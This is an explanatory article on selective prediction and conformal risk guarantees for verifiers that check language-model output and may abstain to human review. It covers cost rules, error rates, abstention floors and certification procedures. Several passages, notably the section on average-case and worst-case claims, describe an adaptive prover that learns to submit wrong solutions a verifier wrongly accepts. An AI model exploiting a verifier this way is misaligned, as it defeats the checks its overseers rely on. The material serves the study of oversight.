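# Selective prediction and conformal guarantees for machine verifiers that abstain

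## Verifiers that may abstain, and what a guarantee about them means

In machine learning, a verifier is a model or program that checks the work of another system, the prover. The prover is usually a language model, and its work may be an answer to a factual question, a worked solution to a mathematics problem or a piece of code. Some verifiers may also abstain, passing a case on without a verdict, often to a human reviewer. Selective prediction is the study of predictors that can abstain. Conformal prediction is a related family of methods that uses a sample of labelled cases to bound the error on new ones. Operators use both to bound the share of accepted work that is wrong, for example at 5 per cent. That bound applies to the average over many cases, and the main dispute about these methods is how useful it is when the prover can exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

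### From a score to a decision

Most verifiers work by assigning a score. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, defines a verifier as a function that takes a context and a candidate and returns a score. The definition also applies to text, where the context is the problem and the candidate is the prover's solution. The operator picks a threshold, and the verifier accepts solutions that score at or above it without further checking and abstains on the rest.

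Unit tests are the simplest example and need no training. A programmer writes down inputs with their expected outputs and runs the submitted code on them, and the score is the share of tests that the code passes. The other common verifiers are learned. A reward model is a neural network that developers train, usually on human comparisons, to give higher numbers to better outputs. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that reads the problem and the solution in its prompt and returns a verdict. Its score comes from the probabilities it assigns to its own words, or from how often repeated runs agree. A probe is much smaller, often a single linear function. Researchers fit it to the prover's hidden states, which are the internal activations the network computes as it writes. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) fitted probes to seven open-weight language models working on grade-school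 mathematics problems, and also computed a simpler score from the probabilities of the words in each solution.

Hand-written verifiers have gaps too. Wan and colleagues note that a robot can end in the state a written rule requires and still have failed the task. Code can also pass every test and fail on an input that the tests don't cover. But a reader can inspect a rule, whereas a learned verifier's errors are much harder to predict. The survey's general finding is that the easier to obtain and more plentiful a verdict is, the weaker it is as evidence about the task.

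Suppose a prover submits 1,000 solutions, 200 of them wrong, and a verifier gives each one a score between 0 and 1. Correct solutions tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. The operator sets the threshold for acceptance at 0.8, and 500 solutions clear it, 475 correct and 25 wrong. The error rate is 20 per cent among all the solutions and 5 per cent among the accepted ones. The other 500 get no verdict, although 325 of them are correct.

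Somebody has to deal with those 500. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a language-model judge of factual answers that tries to reduce the number of cases left for people. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and judges again with the results in its prompt. If it is still uncertain, it abstains and flags the case for human review. With a permitted error rate of 20 per cent, the largest judge settled about 45 per cent of the cases in one set of trivia questions without any search. No humans actually reviewed the flagged cases, which were excluded from the automatic evaluation. Unlike the verifier in the example above, this judge can also confidently rule that an answer is wrong, and its error rate counts mistaken verdicts of both kinds. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a method for choosing among several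 responses. The method first produces a shortlist that contains the human favourite with high probability, then names a single winner only if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or escalates.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) observes that when a declined case goes to another decision maker, the relevant quantity is the output of the whole system. Chow's rule, the classical rule for abstaining, avoids this issue by assigning a fixed penalty to each abstention.

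### The calibration set and the two numbers

The 5 per cent in the example applies to 1,000 solutions that somebody has already marked, but an operator cares about the unmarked ones. The operator can use the marked solutions as a calibration set, which is a set of labelled cases, unused in training, for setting the threshold. They have to stay out of training because a learned score looks better on the examples it was trained on than on new ones. Labels are also scarce. Balaji deliberately used only 67 to 158 calibration problems per model, about as many as an expert could grade by hand.

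Two numbers define the guarantee. The target, alpha (α), is the highest error rate among accepted solutions that the operator will tolerate. The second number, delta (δ), allows for bad luck in the calibration set, which may happen to contain few of the wrong solutions that score well and so make a lenient threshold look safe. Write R(λ) for the true error rate among accepted solutions at threshold λ, over the whole population from which solutions come, and λ̂ for the threshold that the procedure picks from the calibration set. The guarantee is then

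Pr( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over the draw of the calibration set. Take α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10. If a hundred operators each collected their own calibration set and followed the same procedure, one would expect at least ninety of them to end up with a threshold whose true error rate is 5 per cent or less. The others would have a threshold that is too lenient, and they could not tell from their own data that they were the unlucky ones.

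The confidence therefore applies to the procedure rather than to each prediction. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) traces this interpretation to Jerzy Neyman and explains it through betting. A valid 95 per cent method justifies offering odds of 19 to 1 on its next prediction before anyone sees the data, but the person offering them may want to withdraw afterwards. With two possible labels, a valid method that returns a set of labels will sometimes return both, which is certain to be right, and sometimes neither, which is certain to be wrong. Its long-run rate of correct predictions is still 95 per cent. Similarly, a 95 per cent guarantee on accepted solutions does not mean that each accepted solution is 95 per cent likely to be correct.

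The guarantee also holds for a bad verifier. If the scores barely separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, a valid procedure will usually find no threshold it can certify and will abstain on everything. An empty set of accepted solutions contains no errors, so the inequality is satisfied, but the result is not useful.

### Exchangeability

Counting errors in one batch of solutions is informative about another batch only if the two are alike in some sense. These methods need the cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the same cases is equally probable.

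*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) treats exchangeability as the only assumption conformal prediction needs. Draws are exchangeable if reordering a sequence of outcomes does not change its probability. For example, suppose an urn holds eight green marbles and two red ones, and we draw them one at a time without replacement. The chance of red then green is 2/10 × 8/9, or 16/90, and the chance of green then red is 8/10 × 2/9, which is also 16/90. The same holds for every other reordering, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the second marble is red with probability 2/10 if we have not seen the first, but 1/9 if we have seen that the first was red. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, so exchangeability is the weaker assumption.

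*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines the variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the indices, (Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)). In other words, given the unordered collection of values, their order is random. If a verifier's calibration solutions and one new solution are exchangeable, then any solution in the combined set is equally likely to be the new one. Barring ties, the new solution's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank in that set. Conformal methods derive their bounds from this fact, without any assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the verifier is.

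The assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. Balaji had the models write several solutions to each problem, and these are related because a hard problem tends to make all of them worse. He therefore kept all solutions to a problem in the same part of the data and used only one per problem at a time. The failure is more serious when the prover is adaptive, meaning that its submissions depend on the verifier's scores, because its solutions no longer come from the same source as the calibration set.

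### Why abstention appeals

Part of the interest in abstention comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered or chosen to make a model fail. Defences in that field tended to work against the attack their designers had in mind. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) point out that protecting an image classifier against small changes to every pixel does not protect it against small rotations. Nobody can list every such change, so they proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that human judges agreed was plainly a bird or plainly a bicycle, and the defending model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The model could abstain on every attack, but one confident mistake counted as a defeat.

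This is a much smaller demand than being right. *Playing it Safe* (2019) makes the same argument: a model under attack need not find the correct output, as long as it signals its uncertainty. Applied to verifiers, the idea is that an operator need not foresee how a flawed solution might win a high score, as long as the score drops on anything strange. Abstaining on ordinary inputs must still carry a penalty, or the best policy would be to always abstain. *Playing it Safe* penalises abstention on natural images but not on adversarial ones, and the contest run by Brown and colleagues required 80 per cent accuracy on a private set of clean images.

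Current models meet even this smaller requirement unevenly. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), researchers asked the language model GPT-6 Luna to answer 1,000 legal multiple-choice questions and state its confidence in each answer. When none of the listed holdings (points of law that a court decided) was correct, the model still picked one 60 per cent of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Abstaining whenever the confidence fell below 0.90 reduced the wrong picks, but such a threshold has to come from labelled data, because a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for calibration.

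The usefulness of abstention also depends on how hard the task is for the verifier. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one language model defended its answers while a second questioned it, and an answer was accepted only if it survived the questioning unrevised. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, this procedure accepted 77 per cent of the answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, and 84.2 per cent of the accepted answers were correct. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers could vanish or even reverse with weaker pairs of models. This weakens the case for optimism about abstention, because a verifier most needs to abstain when the questions are too hard for it.

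### Average-case and worst-case claims

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks, but this is an average-case claim about a distribution of questions. It gives him no assurance about his own question, which may be of a type that the model always gets wrong.

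A worst-case claim covers every input. The standard form is soundness, a term from the theory of interactive proofs. A verifier is sound if, for every prover, every question and every wrong answer, it accepts with probability at most s, where s is a small number fixed in advance. This must hold even if the prover has read the verifier's specification and has unlimited computing power. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an everyday example of where such a bound can come from. A conference schedule has to meet J requirements, and an organiser picks one at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, regardless of any argument the language model that wrote the schedule produces for it. The bound follows from the structure of the task and needs no calibration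 set.

Learned verifiers seldom come with such a guarantee. Amit and colleagues assume that a person wrote the verifier by hand and proved it sound. Zhang and colleagues observe that the reputation of model-based checkers rests on average performance, which can hide systematic faults. For example, language-model judges agree well with people overall but favour some answers because of their position, length or authorship.

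Wan and colleagues distinguish the uses of a verifier by how the candidates arise. Average accuracy is enough if the verifier sorts a fixed collection of recordings whose makers never saw its score, as long as the two kinds of error are counted separately. If the verifier supplies the reward in training, or decides whether a moving robot may act, the candidates come from a search that can find the verifier's mistakes, so the verifier must have no exploitable region at all.

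In the example of the 1,000 solutions, the verifier accepted 25 wrong solutions at a threshold of 0.8. Suppose these share a feature, such as a confident but invalid algebraic shortcut, and a prover learns to submit only solutions of that kind. The verifier would accept every submission, and all of them would be wrong, even though the scores and the threshold had not changed and the 5 per cent figure was accurate for the original mix. Balaji therefore warns operators not to take a valid guarantee as evidence that a verifier is safe to optimise against.

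The option to abstain would let a bound on average error over accepted cases stand in for worst-case robustness if the verifier's score reliably fell low enough to trigger abstention whenever a prover submitted solutions unlike those in the calibration set. An attack could then reduce the number of solutions accepted, but it could not get wrong ones accepted. However, the calibration set contains only solutions from ordinary use, and counting errors among those does not measure how the score behaves on other solutions.

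## The reject option and the trade between error and acceptance

If the prover does not adapt to the verifier, deciding what to accept means weighing errors against abstentions. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out the best policy for machines reading printed characters that were sometimes too worn to identify. Engineers in that field said a machine "rejected" a character when it declined to read it, and researchers still call the ability to abstain the reject option. For a verifier, "reject" is better kept for the verdict "wrong", which is different from giving no verdict.

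### Chow's rule

Suppose a verifier can accept, reject or abstain. Let p be the probability that a solution is right, given everything the verifier observes about it. Accepting a wrong solution costs a, rejecting a right one costs b, and abstaining costs d in either case. Correct verdicts cost nothing. The expected costs are then

accept: a(1 − p)  reject: bp  abstain: d

and the best policy takes the cheapest action. Accepting costs no more than abstaining when a(1 − p) ≤ d, which means p ≥ 1 − d/a. Rejecting costs no more than abstaining when bp ≤ d, which means p ≤ d/b. Between these two thresholds the verifier should abstain.

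Suppose the loss is a = 10 for accepting a wrong solution, b = 1 for rejecting a correct one, and d = 0.5 for abstaining and sending the solution to a human reviewer. If p is the probability that the solution is correct, the verifier should accept when p is at least 0.95, reject when p is at most 0.5, and abstain in between. At p = 0.8, the expected loss is 2 for accepting, 0.8 for rejecting and 0.5 for abstaining.

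The verifier should abstain for some values of p only if d/b < 1 − d/a, or equivalently if d < ab/(a + b). Here that limit is 10/11, or about 0.91. If a review costs more than this, the verifier should never abstain, and should accept when p is at least a/(a + b) and reject otherwise. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) derives a similar rule that also counts rewards for correct verdicts, and tests it on a neural network that diagnosed diabetes from patients' test results. The test held the cost of abstaining fixed and used seven combinations of the other costs and rewards. Abstaining was worthwhile in only the three combinations with the highest error costs.

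The verifier's estimate of p does not have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only compares p with the thresholds, so in the example 0.96 and 0.99 lead to the same decision. Errors that move the estimate across a threshold do change the decision, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong. If a verifier reports 0.97 for solutions that are right only 90 per cent of the time, it will accept them at an expected cost of 1 each, twice the cost of abstaining.

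### Three error rates

Many operators cannot assign a numerical penalty to an abstention, so they limit the error rate instead. But "error rate" can mean at least three things. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 solutions were wrong, and the verifier accepted 475 right solutions and 25 wrong ones. A better verifier might accept 720 of the 800 right solutions (90 per cent) and 10 of the 200 wrong ones (5 per cent).

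| | Meaning | Earlier verifier | Better verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Share of all solutions accepted | 500/1,000 = 50% | 730/1,000 = 73% |
| Selective error | Probability of being wrong, given acceptance | 25/500 = 5% | 10/730 = 1.4% |
| Joint error | Probability of being both wrong and accepted | 25/1,000 = 2.5% | 10/1,000 = 1% |
| False acceptance rate | Probability of acceptance, given that the solution is wrong | 25/200 = 12.5% | 10/200 = 5% |

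Joint error equals selective error multiplied by the acceptance rate, so it never exceeds selective error, and a verifier can keep it low just by accepting very few solutions. If a verifier accepted only ten of 1,000 solutions and all ten were wrong, its joint error would be 1 per cent and its selective error 100 per cent.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, explain when to use selective error and when to use joint error, which they call generalized risk. Selective error applies to a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted. Joint error is the chance of an undetected mistake for a patient whose case the system has yet to process. Someone who relies on accepted work therefore needs selective error. The false acceptance rate describes only how the verifier treats wrong solutions, whereas selective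 error also depends on how many wrong solutions the prover submits.

### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold yields one acceptance rate and one selective error. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest traces out the risk-coverage curve. The name comes from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). Coverage is the acceptance rate, and risk is the average loss on accepted cases.

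The curve of selective error against acceptance rate always ends at the base error, because the verifier accepts every solution at that point. If 200 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, the base error is 20 per cent, and random scores give a flat line at that level. A perfect ordering puts all 800 right solutions ahead of the 200 wrong ones, so the selective error is zero up to an acceptance rate of 80 per cent. At any higher acceptance rate c, it is 1 − 0.8/c, which is about 11 per cent when c is 0.9. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure real systems by their distance from the perfect-ordering curve.

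Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective error over all acceptance rates. In the example, the area is 0.20 for a random ordering and about 0.02 for a perfect one. The excess area is a system's area minus the area for the perfect ordering.

Traub and colleagues object that the area gives too much weight to mistakes with very high scores. A wrong solution ranked first out of 1,000 raises the selective error at every acceptance rate, especially at low rates, where few other accepted solutions dilute it. It adds about eleven times as much to the area as a wrong solution ranked 500th. They propose plotting joint error instead, which reduces that ratio to about two. This changed the ranking of the scoring methods on five of the six data sets they tested. Neither area is much use to an operator with a fixed error target, who needs to know the acceptance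 rate at that target.

### Three versions of the problem

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways to define the best policy. The cost-based version is Chow's. In the bounded-improvement version, the operator sets a maximum selective error and looks for the policy that accepts the most. In the bounded-coverage version, the operator sets a minimum acceptance rate, perhaps because human reviewers are limited, and looks for the policy with the lowest selective error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the last version the bounded-abstention model.

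Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of policy solves all three problems. It accepts every case whose probability of error is below some threshold and abstains on every case above it. Any other policy accepts some cases while abstaining on less risky ones, so swapping equal numbers of the two lowers the error without changing the acceptance rate. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, but it doesn't require the verdicts to be optimal, so it covers a verifier whose only verdict is "right".

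An operator may need to choose randomly among cases exactly at the threshold. Suppose the verifier can only sort the 1,000 solutions into two groups of 500, with 10 wrong solutions in one group and 190 in the other. Accepting only the better group gives a selective error of 2 per cent. An operator with a 5 per cent target can also accept one in eleven solutions from the worse group, chosen at random. This raises the expected error to exactly 5 per cent and the acceptance rate to about 55 per cent.

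That policy is optimal for the stated target, but each solution it accepts from the bad group has a 38 per cent chance of being wrong. A limit on average error permits this because low error on the safer cases offsets high error on the risky ones. Chow's threshold, by contrast, limits the risk of every accepted case to d/a. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) recommends d/a as the target for average error, which is therefore too lenient. An operator who followed that advice would accept some cases where abstaining had a lower expected loss.

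### Zero error in the noise-free case

El-Yaniv and Wiener study an extreme point on the curve, where the verifier must never be wrong about a case it decides. They assume that one fixed rule determines every label and that this rule belongs to a class the learner knows in advance. The learner keeps every rule in the class that fits all m training examples, and gives a verdict only where the kept rules all agree. Since the true rule is among them, a unanimous verdict must be correct.

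Suppose a program works on files up to some unknown size and crashes on anything larger. In tests it worked on every file up to 40 megabytes and crashed on every file of 55 megabytes or more. The limit could be anywhere between those sizes, so the learner abstains on files between 40 and 55 megabytes and predicts the rest with certainty.

With a finite class of N rules, this learner abstains on a share of cases that is at most of the order of (N + ln(1/δ))/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is inversely proportional to m, the number of training examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other zero-error strategy accepts more, and *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) later improved their acceptance bounds, typically by at least a logarithmic factor. There is no general guarantee for infinite classes. Even for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted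 sum of features with a threshold, some distributions force a zero-error learner to abstain on everything.

The argument for zero error applies to each input separately, so it does not need exchangeability. A prover that adapted to such a verifier could make it abstain more often but could not make it err. However, the argument assumes a class of rules that contains the true standard for a correct proof or a factual answer, and nobody can list a class that is sure to contain it. The argument also assumes correct labels, because a single mislabelled training example can eliminate the true rule. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the assumption of a perfect rule. Under a condition on the noise, a learner that may abstain can then match the performance of the best rule in its class, although that rule may still make mistakes. The strategy that achieves this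 is computationally hard to carry out exactly.

### The abstention floor

Outside the noise-free case, a simple calculation shows how much work a verifier must withhold to meet a target. Let μ be the base error, α the target for selective error and A the acceptance rate. Every wrong output is either accepted or withheld, where withholding includes both abstaining and rejecting. As shares of all outputs, the wrong ones that the verifier accepts make up at most αA, and the wrong ones that it withholds make up at most 1 − A, because that is everything it withholds. Therefore

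μ ≤ αA + (1 − A).

Rearranging gives A ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α), and so

1 − A ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

This constrains the verifier whenever μ exceeds α. With a base error of 20 per cent and a target of 5 per cent, the verifier must withhold at least 15.8 per cent of the solutions. Withholding 15 per cent is too little, even if every withheld solution is wrong. Of 1,000 solutions, 200 are wrong, and removing 150 of those leaves 50 wrong solutions among 850, an error of 5.9 per cent.

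The proof uses no facts about the verifier, so better scores or more calibration data cannot lower the floor, which falls only with a more accurate prover or a looser target. Kotte computed the floor at a target of 10 per cent for six open-weight language models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On CoNLL, a test of finding names in news text, the smallest model had an average error of 0.42 and a floor of 35.6 per cent, while the largest had an error of 0.24 and a floor of 15.6 per cent. (Answers on this test can be partly wrong, but the proof works for any loss between 0 and 1.) On NQ Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, five of the models averaged an error of 0.80, so any valid method would have to withhold at least 78.2 per cent of their answers.

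A verifier reaches the floor only if every output it withholds is wrong. How it ranks the outputs it accepts makes no difference. Kotte divides the abstention that a given score requires into three parts, which are the floor, the part due to how graded losses are spread, and the part due to poor ordering. When outputs are either right or wrong, the second part is zero. The earlier verifier withheld 50 per cent of the solutions to reach a 5 per cent error. If 0.8 was the most lenient threshold that met the target, about 34 of those 50 percentage points came from poor ordering. An operator who wants a finite-sample certificate usually has to withhold more.

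### Why the ordering of scores matters

A score is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the solutions that score 0.8 are right. Rabanser and Papernot show that improving calibration often has no effect on selective prediction. Suppose an operator replaces every score by its square. The threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.64, and the verifier accepts the same 500 solutions. The same is true of any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores. A verifier that gives every solution a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated when the base error is 20 per cent, but it is useless for choosing among them.

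Franc and colleagues show theoretically that any score that ranks cases by their true risk is enough to construct the optimal policy. An operator who applies Chow's thresholds directly still needs calibrated scores, because a score of 0.95 must then correspond to a 95 per cent chance of being correct.

Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With more than two possible labels, this can reorder some cases, though the benefit is small. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on images from 100 categories, temperature scaling made the scores much better calibrated but left the excess area largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, reduced the excess area the most.

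An earlier approach was to train a network to abstain. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) added a second output to an image classifier that decides whether to answer, and trained both outputs together for a chosen acceptance rate. They compare this to an exam in which students answer only five of ten questions and so can do well by studying just five topics. When answering 70 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, SelectiveNet got 0.32 per cent of its answers wrong, against 0.42 per cent for an ordinary network with a threshold on its highest output probability. However, each acceptance rate required training a separate network. Other training methods and ensembles have followed, but Rabanser and Papernot cite a large comparison in which the highest output probability was often hard to beat.

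A common score for language models is based on entropy, which measures how widely a model's possible answers are spread. To compute semantic entropy, a program samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures the spread across groups. An answer that the model repeats every time has zero entropy and so looks safe. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, Qwen3 4B gave many answers with almost no entropy, some right and some wrong, and a threshold on entropy cannot separate answers with the same score.

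They also trained a probe on the models' internal representations of the questions to predict whether each answer would be right. The table compares the two scores on the trivia questions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks as safer than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
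| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Entropy does at least as well as the probe on three of the four models, so these averages hide the problem that appears at strict targets. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, no entropy score could reduce the selective error to 15 per cent without withholding nearly every answer. Combining entropy with the probe lowered the achievable error. The combination also helped in most of the other tests, but it did not reliably improve on semantic entropy for a harder set of medical questions. All the questions had short answers, so the results may not apply to long solutions.

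Kotte had less success combining scores, which raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on average and certified no setting that a single score had not. The tasks and models differed, but a likely reason is that Kotte's scores all came from the model's output probabilities and repeated samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer with high probability every time, all of these scores tend to rank that answer as safe.

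## Certifying an acceptance threshold from labelled examples

In the 1,000-solution example, 25 of the 500 accepted solutions were wrong, which is exactly 5 per cent. That does not justify a 5 per cent guarantee, because the calibration set may have been a lucky draw. An operator who picks the most lenient threshold whose observed error meets the target can expect to miss the target on new work about half the time. For a certificate, which is a threshold with a finite-sample guarantee, the observed error must fall below the target by a margin that depends on the number of accepted calibration cases, δ, and the number of thresholds the operator tried.

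### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the operator fixed one threshold before seeing any calibration labels. Let n be the number of calibration cases accepted at that threshold and e the number of those that are wrong. Each case is either withheld, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove that if the cases are independent draws from one distribution (a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability), then for a given n, e follows a binomial distribution with n trials and error probability R, the true selective error.

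The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value b that solves

Pr( Bin(n, b) ≤ e ) = δ.

If the true error rate were higher than b, the probability of seeing e or fewer errors would be below δ. The bound b is therefore below the true error rate in at most a fraction δ of calibration draws. With 25 errors among 500 accepted solutions and δ = 0.10, b is about 6.5 per cent, so the operator cannot certify a 5 per cent target.

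The same calculation works as a test. The operator computes Pr(Bin(n, α) ≤ e), the chance of e or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly α, and certifies the threshold if this probability is at most δ. With 500 accepted solutions and a 5 per cent target, the threshold passes with at most 18 errors, an observed rate of 3.6 per cent.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

In practice operators want to use the labels to find a good threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a binary search called Selection with Guaranteed Risk. Given m calibration cases, let k be log₂ m rounded up. The procedure runs as follows:

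1. Sort the calibration cases by score.
2. Take the score of the middle case as a trial threshold.
3. Count the cases at or above it and the errors among them, and compute the exact binomial bound with δ/k in place of δ.
4. If the bound is below the target, move halfway towards the lenient end of the remaining range. Otherwise move halfway towards the strict end.
5. After k trials, return the last threshold together with its bound.

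The returned bound can be above the target if the scores order the cases badly, so the operator has to check it.

Dividing by k, known as the Bonferroni correction, accounts for trying several thresholds on the same data. Suppose an operator tests 20 thresholds that are all slightly too lenient, and each has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 88 per cent of the time. The tests overlap, because a lenient threshold accepts everything that a strict one does, so the true figure is lower, but it can still exceed 10 per cent. The chance that at least one of k bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, so if each fails with probability at most δ/k, the chance of any failure is at most δ.

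The correction for testing several thresholds is easy to leave out. The theorem in Dong and Shinnou covers K thresholds chosen in advance, each tested at δ/K. Their printed algorithm tests every score in the calibration set at the full δ and keeps the most lenient one that passes, so the theorem does not apply to it. The correction in Selection with Guaranteed Risk also has a gap. Its proof treats the k trial thresholds as fixed, but the search uses the labels to choose each one, so different labels would have led to different thresholds.

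Balaji closes this gap by fixing up to 20 acceptance sizes in advance, such as the top 10 or top 20 cases, and testing each at δ/20. He also excludes the case that sets the threshold from the count, since including it requires an extra assumption about errors near the threshold. Splitting δ makes each test stricter. With 500 accepted solutions, a 5 per cent target and δ = 0.10, testing 20 thresholds instead of one lowers the permitted number of errors from 18 to 12.

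Large calibration sets make that drawback small. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10 and set δ to only 0.001. With a target error rate of 1 per cent, their classifier answered 78.6 per cent of the test images and got 0.92 per cent of those wrong. For ImageNet, which is much harder and has 1,000 categories, they used about 25,000 labelled images and counted an answer as right if the true category was among the network's top five guesses. The better of two networks answered 59 per cent of the test images at a 2 per cent target. Every test error they reported was below its bound.

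### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how to avoid splitting δ. For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the true error exceeds α, using a test such as the binomial one above. Any standard correction for multiple tests then gives a set of thresholds that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all have true error at most α. The operator can choose any threshold in this set, even by looking at the calibration data again.

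Fixed-sequence testing is the correction that suits a list of thresholds. The operator orders the thresholds, usually from strict to lenient, before seeing the calibration labels, then tests each in turn at the full δ. The procedure stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed.

This is valid because the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold, meaning one whose true error exceeds α, only if it passes the first unsafe threshold in the order. A single test at level δ passes that threshold with probability at most δ, so the procedure certifies an unsafe threshold with probability at most δ, however many thresholds are on the list.

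The proof does not assume that stricter thresholds have lower error. Selective error can rise as the threshold gets stricter, for example when a verifier's most confident verdicts include a few mistakes. The guarantee still holds in that case, but an early failure may stop the procedure before it reaches a good threshold. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues avoided tests on tiny samples by dropping every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. At their target of 15 per cent, a set of 25 can pass with one error.

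### The certification floor

A threshold that accepts very few calibration cases cannot pass even if all of them are right. If the true error were α, the chance of no errors in n accepted cases would be (1 − α)ⁿ. To certify the threshold at level δ′, this chance must be at most δ′, so

n ≥ ln(1/δ′) / −ln(1 − α).

Balaji calls this minimum the certification floor. It is separate from the abstention floor, which limits how much a verifier can accept no matter how many labels the operator has. For α = δ = 0.10 and a single threshold, the formula gives 2.303/0.105 = 21.9, so the operator needs 22 accepted cases with no errors. With 20 candidate thresholds, δ′ is 0.005, and the requirement rises to 5.298/0.105 = 50.3, or 51 cases.

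These are accepted cases, so the calibration set usually has to be much larger. Errors among them raise the requirement too. With 20 thresholds and a 10 per cent target, about 195 accepted cases are needed if 5 per cent of them are wrong, which is more than any of Balaji's calibration sets contained. One of his models, Qwen3-8B, had a base error of about 9 per cent and 74 calibration problems. Certifying even that base error as the target required the 58 highest-scoring solutions to be correct, although about seven of the 74 were wrong and the scores were only slightly better than chance.

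The floor is also a problem for fixed-sequence testing. The strictest threshold in Balaji's list accepted nine cases. Nine correct solutions cannot certify any target below 23 per cent, so for a lower target, a sequence that starts at this threshold fails its first test and stops.

### Starting at the floor

Balaji therefore starts the sequence at a threshold that accepts enough cases to pass the test. The candidate thresholds come from the scores of the training problems and would accept 2 per cent of those problems, then 4 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent. The first test uses the strictest threshold that should accept at least c times the floor for a single threshold, where c is between 1 and 4. The procedure then tests increasingly lenient thresholds, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. Balaji chooses the thresholds, their order and the starting point without using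 the calibration labels, so the proof for fixed-sequence testing applies.

Starting at the floor (c = 1) works badly because one error ends the procedure. Suppose there are 154 calibration problems and the target is 12.2 per cent. The floor is then 18 cases, so with c = 3 the first threshold should accept at least 54. The 36 per cent threshold accepts about 55, and a set of that size can pass with up to three errors. Balaji picks c by simulating calibration sets with the accuracy and ranking quality he measured on the training problems. If the simulation is unrealistic, the procedure accepts less work than it could, but the guarantee still holds.

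He compared this method with the 20-way split on 21 model-score pairs, with δ = 0.10. The table gives the mean acceptance rate over repeated random splits of the data, where a failure to certify anything counts as zero.

| Target | 20-way split of δ | Floor-started sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to base error | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Three quarters of base error | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Half of base error | 0.004 | 0.033 |

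At three quarters of base error, the new method issued a certificate in 28 per cent of the splits, up from 10 per cent. Cutting the candidate thresholds from 20 to 5 would have raised the acceptance rate only to 0.07. Testing only the starting threshold gave 0.10, and continuing to more lenient thresholds added the rest of the increase.

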